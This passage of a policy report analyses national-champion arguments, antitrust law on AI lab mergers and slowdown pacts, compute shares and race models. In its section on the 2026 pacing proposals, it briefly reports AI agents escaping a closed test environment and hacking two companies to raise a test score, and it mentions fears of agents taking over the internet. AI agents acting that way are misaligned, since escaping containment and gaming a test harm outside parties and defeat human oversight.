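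The Pentagon now wants more competition and recommends closer scrutiny of mergers. It argues that consolidation can weaken firms' incentives to innovate and leave the armed forces short of supplies, but acknowledges that studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices for weapons programmes. Its warning about innovation is a judgement, because it gives no measure of whether innovation slowed after the mergers.

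The defence industry is a closer comparison for a pooled national AI project than for a private champion. The Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon, whereas AI labs sell to businesses and the public worldwide. Defence firms also merged because their market was shrinking, while the leading AI labs are growing as fast as any companies of their size ever have.

### Newcomers in AI

Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025), an opinion article, argues that several of the most important advances in AI have come from firms that no government would have picked as a champion, citing OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but their managers held it back. One theory is that the managers feared it would damage Google's search business, which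 would be a clear case of Arrow's replacement effect.

China's government had favoured Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba with money and helpful policies, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had used AI for trading. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the latest American reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. It had learned from models that other developers had published.

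These cases show that outsiders can overtake favoured firms and that a state may choose the wrong champion. They are weaker evidence that several firms advance faster than one. The article looks only at start-ups that succeeded, and it argues for a policy rather than testing a hypothesis. DeepSeek has not overtaken the American leaders. Google has recovered from its slow start and is one of the three leading labs, which suggests that newcomers can spur a large firm to improve as well as replace it.

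The newcomers also relied on the incumbents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. A start-up can still challenge the leaders with a new idea, but it now needs a large supplier willing to rent it chips.

### How the labs divide their compute

The strongest practical argument for a merger is that it would give one research programme more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the five largest American labs were using at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

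| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

A merger of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have had about 2.6 times OpenAI's compute, and a merger of all five firms about 3.5 times. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. At that pace, OpenAI alone would reach those levels in about eight and eleven months, respectively. Merging would therefore provide a one-time gain equal to less than a year of OpenAI's growth. Under Gan's square-root rule, 2.6 times the compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast.

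Even that assumes the merged lab could devote the same share of its chips to research as the separate labs did. It would still have to serve all three labs' customers unless it turned some away. A merger also adds no chips to the country's total. As Akimitsu points out, a single company does nearly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI processors need, and combining its customers would not increase its output.

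A government could move more compute into frontier research without merging any labs. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Labs can also rent chips from each other, which can shift compute to a lab that has more use for it while both firms stay independent. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second.

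Compute does not reliably predict who will lead. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, less than Anthropic alone was using, yet the best Chinese models have trailed the American ones by only months. Chinese companies have stayed this close partly by renting chips abroad and learning from American work, so the small gap doesn't show that chips are unimportant.

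Anthropic's rise is a better test, because it had the same access to American chips and staff as its rivals. It reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. Its spending has since been catching up, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By November its Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of OpenAI's best model in the Artificial Analysis ranking. A government choosing a champion by compute at the end of 2025 would probably have picked OpenAI or Google.

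## The national-champion argument in antitrust law

A government that wanted a national champion in AI might have to let two leading labs merge, or drop its cases against a company that had grown too powerful at home. Either choice could conflict with antitrust law. Some technology companies and think tanks argue that enforcers should be less strict with large American firms because of competition with China. American courts do not accept this argument as a defence for a harmful merger, but it can still persuade the officials who decide whether to sue.

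### The case for sparing large firms

Large technology companies used this argument well before the current AI race. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), which criticizes the argument, quotes the notes that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, brought to a 2018 congressional hearing: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, used the same reasoning against a group of antitrust bills in Congress, none of which became law. One bill would have made large platforms share data with other companies, including foreign ones. Another would have restricted their acquisitions but not those of foreign rivals. CCIA warned that the bills would expose American data and intellectual property, make cyber defence harder and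 end up "undermining U.S. tech leadership". Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then wrote a similar letter. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies, so the letter is weak evidence of independent support.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a broader version of the argument in July 2025. It wants enforcers to consider "the competition of the U.S. tech sector against global rivals" and points out that only very large firms can pay for AI infrastructure. Its historical example is Xerox, which lost most of its market to Japanese companies after a long antitrust case. But the case also made copiers cheaper for Americans, and one firm's decline does not show that the country lost overall. R Street wants antitrust cases to address particular violations instead of size, but it does not ask for immunity.

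*Antitrust and AI*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's summary of testimony to Congress in 2025, concludes that "heavy-handed antitrust enforcement is premature" because newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models and face strong rivals, including Google, Meta and Mistral AI. It adds that China is trying to take technological leadership from the United States by winning in AI. Strong competition is a reason to leave the labs alone but not to let them merge, because a merger would reduce that competition.

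The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Missing Rival* criticises regulators for worrying about a few Western companies while ignoring Chinese developers when they define AI markets: "China is missing from the case file." If customers can switch to Chinese models in practice, ordinary antitrust analysis should already count those models as competitors, without any special treatment for American firms.

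### The case against

Critics reply that dominant firms can make a country less secure. In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, Sitaraman (2020) calls the champion argument backwards because many of the largest American technology companies were working in China or trying to enter. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, and Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government. China could threaten such a company's sales to influence how it lobbied in Washington. With many smaller companies, some would probably stay out of China and be harder to pressure.

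Sitaraman considers the opposite possibility, that a monopolist might be rich enough to ignore the Chinese market, but finds that the big companies were still eager to expand there. This finding applies less to today's labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Sitaraman's other main argument is that a government with few suppliers depends on each one and may end up paying for monopoly profits instead of research, and this still applies to the labs.

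Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, cited Boeing as a warning in a 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Boeing became the only American maker of large passenger jets after it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and Khan linked its later decline in quality to the lack of a domestic competitor. Boeing still had to compete with Europe's Airbus, so foreign competition was apparently not enough to maintain quality. But Boeing is only one company, and its problems may have been due more to bad management than to the merger.

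President Biden took the same side in his 2021 executive order on competition, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization, but rather the promotion of competition". President Trump revoked the order in August 2025. The AI Now Institute adds that China has tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, although some observers think it did so mainly to bring the companies under state control.

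Evidence from other industries also supports the critics, since it mostly suggests that competition promotes innovation. But American judges do not decide merger cases by asking which policy would best help the country compete with China.

### How American courts judge a merger

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The government only has to prove an appreciable danger that prices will rise, not that they will. It usually begins with market shares. If these make the merger look harmful, the companies have to rebut that evidence, and if they succeed, the government has to produce more evidence.

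The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) sets out the usual thresholds for presuming that a merger is illegal. Courts generally do so if the merger creates a firm with at least 30 percent of the market. In their 2023 guidelines, the enforcement agencies also presume harm if a merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The guidelines do not bind judges, but judges often find them persuasive.

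Market shares depend on which products and sellers are included in the market. To test a proposed market, economists imagine that one firm controls every product in it and raises prices slightly. If the firm would lose so many customers to other products that the increase would be unprofitable, the proposed market is too narrow and should include some of those products.

Foreign competitors count in American antitrust analysis if American customers could realistically turn to them. In 2004 a court let Oracle buy PeopleSoft, a competing software company, partly because it accepted that the market was worldwide and included all of SAP, a German firm. In the Alcoa monopoly case of 1945, by contrast, the court left out most foreign aluminium capacity because of shipping costs and tariffs. AI models cost almost nothing to ship, which helps the argument for a worldwide market, but security rules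 can keep customers from using foreign ones.

Companies have also tried to justify a merger by its benefits in a different market. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second- and third-largest banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge. They argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York banks for large loans and would help the local economy. The Supreme Court refused to weigh these gains against the harm to competition in Philadelphia. It reasoned that otherwise every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader. The argument for a national AI champion has the same form, with Chinese labs in place of the New York banks.

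Congress can make exceptions to antitrust law, as it did in 1966 when it allowed bank mergers whose benefits to the community clearly outweighed the harm to competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act has no such exception for AI labs or national security. The president can block a foreign takeover on security grounds, as Trump did in 2018 with a bid for the chip designer Qualcomm, but cannot use those grounds to approve a domestic merger that breaks antitrust law.

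### National security in *FTC v. Qualcomm*

Security can still affect what a court orders and when. The best example is a case about Qualcomm's business practices, not a merger. Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents essential to those networks. The FTC sued it in 2017 for illegally protecting its monopoly in two kinds of modem chip. Qualcomm refused to license the patents to rival chipmakers, and sold chips only to phone makers that had bought a patent licence. In May 2019 a district court ruled for the FTC and ordered Qualcomm to change both practices.

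Qualcomm appealed and asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to suspend much of the order during the appeal. Although the Justice Department shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, it sided with Qualcomm. Its *United States’ Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm’s Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) argued that the ruling misapplied antitrust law and could endanger national security.

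Officials from the Defense and Energy departments added sworn statements. Ellen Lord, an under secretary of defense, described Qualcomm as the leader in 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, and as the only supplier on some classified projects. Lord warned that losing revenue would reduce Qualcomm's research and its influence over 5G standards. She said China would probably fill the gap, which could make cyber-espionage easier. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, doubted that any other American company could take Qualcomm's place.

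The FTC (2019) opposed the request, arguing that a long trial had established years of anticompetitive conduct. In August 2019 the Ninth Circuit suspended the disputed parts of the order (*Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, 2019). Judges deciding whether to suspend an order consider whether the appeal has a fair chance, who would be harmed by granting or refusing the suspension, and where the public interest lies. The judges discussed the security statements only under the public interest, remarking that "the government itself is divided". They found that Qualcomm had a fair chance of winning under ordinary antitrust rules and that having to renegotiate its contracts would cause it irreparable harm, so they might well have granted the suspension without the security argument.

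The Ninth Circuit reversed the district court's ruling in August 2020. Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020) summarises the main point as that anticompetitive behaviour is illegal but "hypercompetitive" behaviour is not. The opinion did not mention national security. According to IPWatchdog's *Qualcomm Vindicated in Ninth Circuit Reversal of California Court’s Antitrust Ruling* (2020), the judges also held that harm to customers outside the relevant markets was beyond the scope of antitrust law. This helped Qualcomm, but the same focus on the relevant market would hurt a company that defended a merger by citing its benefits abroad.

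The Defense Department's argument depended on Qualcomm having no American equal. Lord wrote that the department did not mind which American company or companies led in 5G, but that nobody could replace Qualcomm in the short term. The United States has three leading AI labs, so none of them can yet make this argument as convincingly. If they merged, the merged company could use the same argument against any later attempt to restrain it.

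### A merger with support from security officials

The government can also accept the champion argument outside court by dropping or settling a case. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, behind Cisco. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal a year later.

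According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, HPE then argued that the merger would benefit national security. In May 2025 one of its executives and a lobbyist met the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Defense Department official. Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told HPE in June that she did not think creating national champions through consolidation would make the country more secure. The division wanted the merged company to sell a large part of Juniper's business, including its wireless networks.

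HPE then bypassed the division and went to senior Justice Department officials, who settled within weeks on much easier terms. HPE agreed to sell a small product line, with 0.1 percent of the market by one estimate, and to license some of Juniper's software. The department later fired two of Slater's deputies, and Slater left in February 2026. The CIA director and other intelligence officials had supported HPE, but so had well-connected lobbyists, and the department risked losing at trial, so it is hard to tell how much the security argument contributed.

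HPE also argued that the merger would help it compete with Cisco. Judge P. Casey Pitts, who reviewed the settlement, cited earlier decisions that rejected this kind of defence. In 2024, for example, a court refused to let the supermarket company Kroger merge with a competitor to challenge an "industry giant". But the Tunney Act of 1974 required Pitts to decide only whether the settlement was in the public interest, not to rule on the merger itself, and the Justice Department could have dropped the case if Pitts had rejected the settlement. Pitts approved it in August 2026, reasoning that its conditions were better than none.

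HPE had broken the Tunney Act's disclosure rules by leaving out its contacts with security officials. The public learned of those contacts because a group of states joined the case. In the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts question whether the act can still police such deals. The states can challenge the merger themselves. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* objects that Americans "deserve better" than this settlement.

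Slater's scepticism was common among enforcers in 2025. The R Street Institute quotes Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, as writing that "Big is bad", and complains that the new enforcers resembled Khan in their distrust of large companies. The White House was more sympathetic to the industry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review Biden-era investigations and make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

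### If two leading labs proposed to merge

If two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to merge, they would have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait, normally 30 days, before completing the deal. One of the agencies would probably ask for internal documents, which could take the companies many months to provide, and then decide whether to sue. States could sue separately, and the European Union and Britain might also investigate.

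The result in court would depend heavily on how the court defined the market. The table applies the American thresholds to four possible markets. The market shares are assumptions, but the last two rows start from Akimitsu's indexes for OpenRouter and for frontier model releases.

| Possible market | Share of each merging lab | Index before | Index after | Presumed harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
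| The three leading American labs | 33% | 3,333 | 5,556 | Yes |
| The three leaders with 25% each, and five Chinese or smaller American labs with 5% each | 25% | 2,000 | 3,250 | Yes |
| All models on OpenRouter | 10% | 1,150 | 1,350 | No |
| All developers, by number of frontier models released | 5% | 490 | 540 | No |

The labs would argue for something like the third row, since Chinese models are cheap and many customers already use them. The government would answer that the best Chinese models are months behind and that some customers, such as defence contractors, cannot use them. The guidelines allow it to define a market around such customers. The government would also look for documents in which each lab treated the other as its main threat. In the HPE case, it found an internal campaign called "Beat Mist", named after Juniper's wireless business.

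The labs would have trouble combining this argument with one about national security. To widen the market to include Chinese models, they would have to show that American customers could safely switch to them, but the security case requires arguing that the country cannot safely depend on those models. Both claims could be true if they applied to different customers, but then the merger might still harm the customers who have to buy American models.

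Merging labs could also claim that pooling their chips would produce better models. Courts are sceptical of such claims and expect the companies to show that the gain depends on the merger and would benefit customers in the same market. Labs already rent chips from one another, so a judge could reasonably ask why they needed to merge. The leading labs would also struggle to claim that one of them would otherwise fail, when their revenues are growing so fast.

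A safety argument for a merger would face a different problem. In most race models, a merger makes AI safer by reducing the pressure on labs to get ahead of each other. Antitrust law treats the loss of that pressure as the harm, so a lab that promised to release models more slowly after a merger would help the government prove its case.

On these facts, the government would probably win if it sued and persuaded the judge that frontier models were a separate market. Whether it would sue is less certain. The HPE case suggests that an administration that wanted a champion could approve the merger with light conditions, and that a judge could do little about it. The states would then be the main obstacle to the merger.

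### Investments and hiring deals

Companies can combine part of their business without fully merging. According to ITIF, a typical deal between a cloud company and an AI lab gives the cloud company shares in the lab and part of its revenue. The lab agrees to use the cloud company's services, and the two may develop technology together. Microsoft has such a deal with OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

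Google is an unusual investor in Anthropic because the two companies also compete. If a company owns 15 percent of a competitor, it gets back about 15 cents of every dollar of profit it loses to that competitor, so it has slightly less reason to compete for customers. A full merger would remove that reason. Section 7 also covers partial purchases of shares, but the government would have to show that such a modest effect could substantially lessen competition.

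In January 2025 the FTC warned that these partnerships could harm competition. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya later told Congress that the partnerships might lead cloud companies to limit other AI start-ups' access to their platforms. The FTC under Trump continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that covers this concern and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. ITIF thinks the deals are unlikely to break the law because competition is strong in both cloud services and models, and because start-ups need the money.

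A company can also hire most of a lab's staff and license its technology, leaving the rest of the firm independent. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024, reportedly for about $650 million. Such a deal may avoid the American notification rules because the buyer does not formally acquire the company. Britain's competition authority decided that it could review the deal as a merger, but approved it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Hiring the core staff of one of the three leaders would be much harder to defend, since it could remove a major competitor even if the company remained a separate legal entity.

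### Europe after Siemens-Alstom

Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France wanted to merge their rail businesses, partly to compete with CRRC, China's huge state-owned trainmaker. The European Commission blocked the merger in February 2019 because it expected the deal to raise prices for signalling systems and very fast trains. It considered CRRC but thought the company was unlikely to become a serious competitor in Europe soon.

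The French and German governments responded with a joint plan for more European champions. They raised the possibility of letting ministers from the member states overrule the Commission in some cases. The EU did not adopt that idea, but Germany has a national version. If the public interest is strong enough, its economy minister can approve a merger that the competition authority has blocked.

The debate has since moved to the Commission's merger guidelines, which date mainly from 2004. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended letting companies defend a merger by showing that it would increase innovation. The Commission began revising the guidelines in May 2025 and asked how it should consider scale, investment, innovation and security of supply. Giving these factors more weight would make it easier to defend a merger between European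 AI developers. But the companies would still need evidence that the merger itself would produce the benefits, and a larger European lab might not catch up with the American leaders.

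## Agreements to slow down between firms that stay separate

In most race models, a merger makes AI safer because it reduces the pressure on labs to hurry. Labs that stay separate could get much of the same benefit by agreeing to slow down, or by obeying a law that slows all of them. In theory, two labs may hold back without an agreement if the danger is great enough and each can see what the other is doing. In September 2026, the heads of four American labs spoke in favour of slowing down together. Six days later, four subscribers sued the labs under antitrust law.

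### When rivals hold back without an agreement

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, which is below 1, so firms that race eventually get ahead of it. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause, their existing models stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

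At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β, which is smaller than α. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both only keep pace with safety work, it grows at g(α − β), but without any danger. Suppose the danger is a constant λ a year above the safe level. Both firms then do better by racing if

λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

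and no promise to hold back would last. If λ is higher than this, both would be better off holding back, but each may still race because it expects the other to.

Constant racing stops being an equilibrium only if

λ > (1 − g)α

A firm that is slightly ahead then gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The leader's capability determines the danger, so by slowing down, the leader can remove the danger until its rival catches up. This is worth more to the leader than the growth it gives up.

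The table uses hypothetical numbers, with α at 60 percent, β at 40 percent, a discount rate of 25 percent, and safety work that moves at half the firms' top speed.

| Danger per year above the safe level | What two level firms do | Longest pause they will accept | Longest time a firm can hide its progress before restraint fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Race | None | Restraint always fails |
| 12% | Race or hold back | 7 months | 8 months |
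| 20% | Race or hold back | 24 months | 44 months |
| 40% | Hold back | 37 months | No limit |

When two evenly matched firms hold back, they race until they reach the safe level and then keep pace with safety work. If they are already above that level, they pause, provided safety work will catch up soon enough. At a danger of 20 percent, they will pause for up to 24 months. If the pause would have to be longer, they race, because they would live with the danger and lose growth throughout it.

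In the two middle rows, the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. At 20 percent, holding back is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm if both do it, while racing is worth only 4 if both race, but a firm that slowed down alone would fall behind. A public promise to slow down could help if the other firm believed it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is ahead also loses its lead, because it slows down while the other firm races until the two are level. If safety work is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. Faster safety work makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. In the example, if safety work moved at three quarters of the firms' top speed, they could hold back at a danger of 5 percent instead of 10.

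Restraint is harder to keep up if the firms can't see each other's best AI systems. Labs usually have stronger systems than the ones they have released. In another version of the model, a firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before the other responds. At a danger of 12 percent, restraint fails if the lag is longer than about eight months. With any lag, racing is also a possible outcome, even at a danger of 40 percent.

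This version assumes that a model does no harm until its developer deploys it, which probably makes secrecy look safer than it is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider only two firms, while the United States has several frontier labs, and more firms would be harder to watch. On the other hand, they assume that firms care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would hold back more readily.

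### When only one lab slows down

In Gan's calibrated model, a lab that holds back alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs adopts the research share that a common rule would set, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so one lab achieves about 27 percent of the reduction. The other labs take that lab's restraint into account when they choose their own shares, but every lab then keeps its share for the whole period, so none can make its restraint depend on what its rivals do later.

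Most of this reduction comes from the careful lab's own system. If the other two carried on as before, the risk would be about 61 percent, so their response accounts for only about 4 points. They are now more likely to win the prize, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe, but a head start also improves their odds by more than it did. For a small amount of restraint, the other labs slow down only if

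Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize, B is what each lab is worth without it, and N is the number of labs. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with four labs more than eight times. If it is worth less, the other labs speed up.

In this model, if all three labs voluntarily pledged to slow down, each would break the pledge. At the slow pace a common rule would set, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percent, but a lab that is free to choose will wait another month only if that lowers it by at least 8.3 percent.

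Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because the firms in their model can start racing again if a rival cheats, and the fear of this deters cheating. Like these firms, real labs can change their plans within months, but they see only part of what their rivals are doing. A voluntary slowdown would probably work better than Gan's figures suggest if outsiders could check that labs were keeping to it.

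### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab paused. None could be confident that the others would do the same.

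By June 2026, Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused the company's model training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

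Staff at several labs then signed an open letter that eventually drew signatures from more than 1,300 computer scientists. Fortune (2026) described it as careful and slightly vague. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the agents in the OpenAI incident could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

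Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

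Evaluators inside each lab would address hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a lab could no longer race in secret for months. But the evaluators would have to tell someone outside the lab what they saw, and if that information reached competitors, it could create an antitrust problem of its own.

Amodei knew that the second step was legally difficult. He wrote that the government did not have to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

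On 14 September Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg refused to join. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited liability and competition as reasons. Besides its legal significance, his refusal matters for the theory because a lab outside the agreement can catch up while the others slow down.

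Some critics objected to who was asking for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its position. This doesn't make Amodei's reasons wrong, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that holds back loses its lead. But that depends on the others being allowed to catch up, and an agreement that slowed every lab equally would preserve their current ranking.

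The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September relies on audits instead and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because a lab still gains as much by going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk if they led labs to do more safety work, although in the model the labs offset some of that benefit by racing harder.

### The lawsuit and the waiver

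Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which lowers the value of a subscription. They want an injunction and damages of three times any loss they can prove.

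The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

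The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lawyer argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the largest companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. This concedes little, because American courts have protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since the 1960s.

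The case has obvious weaknesses. Competitors who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Several executives could say they were supporting a government framework. Lehane's account of weeks of joint work is more useful to the plaintiffs, but how useful depends on what the labs discussed, because sharing test methods is very different from agreeing to delay a model. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, so they may also struggle to show that a slowdown had already harmed subscribers.

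No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026, and the companies do not appear to have received a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than Amodei's waiver for certain conversations. The administration's "moat-digging" remark implies that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. President Trump had already rejected their calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also had doubts.

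A smaller exemption might have a better chance of passing. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, that would let labs share information about threats. Congress passed a similar exemption for cyber threats in 2015. The Banks-Schiff bill would not cover an agreement about speed.

An American waiver would not protect the labs abroad. Constantin notes that in Europe they would have nobody to ask for one. Since 2004, companies there have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption, although the European Commission can give informal guidance.

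### What antitrust law allows

Merger law concerns how a combined firm might affect competition, while Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the law behind the *Buist* case, forbids agreements between separate firms that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, however good the reasons for them. One is a naked restraint, an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output that is not part of any useful joint activity.

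A coordinated pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's warning in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits automatically. But the Court applied the rule of reason there, because college sports teams have to agree on some rules to hold a competition. AI labs would have trouble making the same argument, because they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

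Even the rule of reason might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the country, and that judges could not make an exception for an industry that thought competition was too dangerous.

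The labs could argue that their case differs from the engineers' because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the lab. A badly designed bridge mainly threatens the people who use it, and the customer who pays for it can ask for a better design. Felstead thinks a court might treat the labs more leniently because of this difference, particularly if outside tests triggered the pause. But the engineers had also warned of danger to the general public, so the labs could not count on winning.

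An older case shows why judges are suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution-control equipment. The companies had presented their joint work as cooperation for the public good and settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to develop a technology more slowly can therefore break the law even when nobody discusses prices.

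The legal risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other labs then pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions, from a voluntary one to a formal agreement. The table includes three of these versions and two other arrangements.

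| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Small |
| Labs do safety research or testing together | Usually moderate or low, under the rule of reason | Little direct effect |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test stops another's work | Large if most labs join |
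| Labs sign an agreement with each other to pause | High, with a chance of automatic condemnation | Large if they keep it |
| A law requires all labs to pause | Very low | Large |

To make a pause work, labs need clear commitments, notice of each other's failures, inspections and penalties for cheating. These features also create most of the legal risk, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Even if a lab expects to win, its lawyers have to consider years of litigation and possible treble damages. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government decides.

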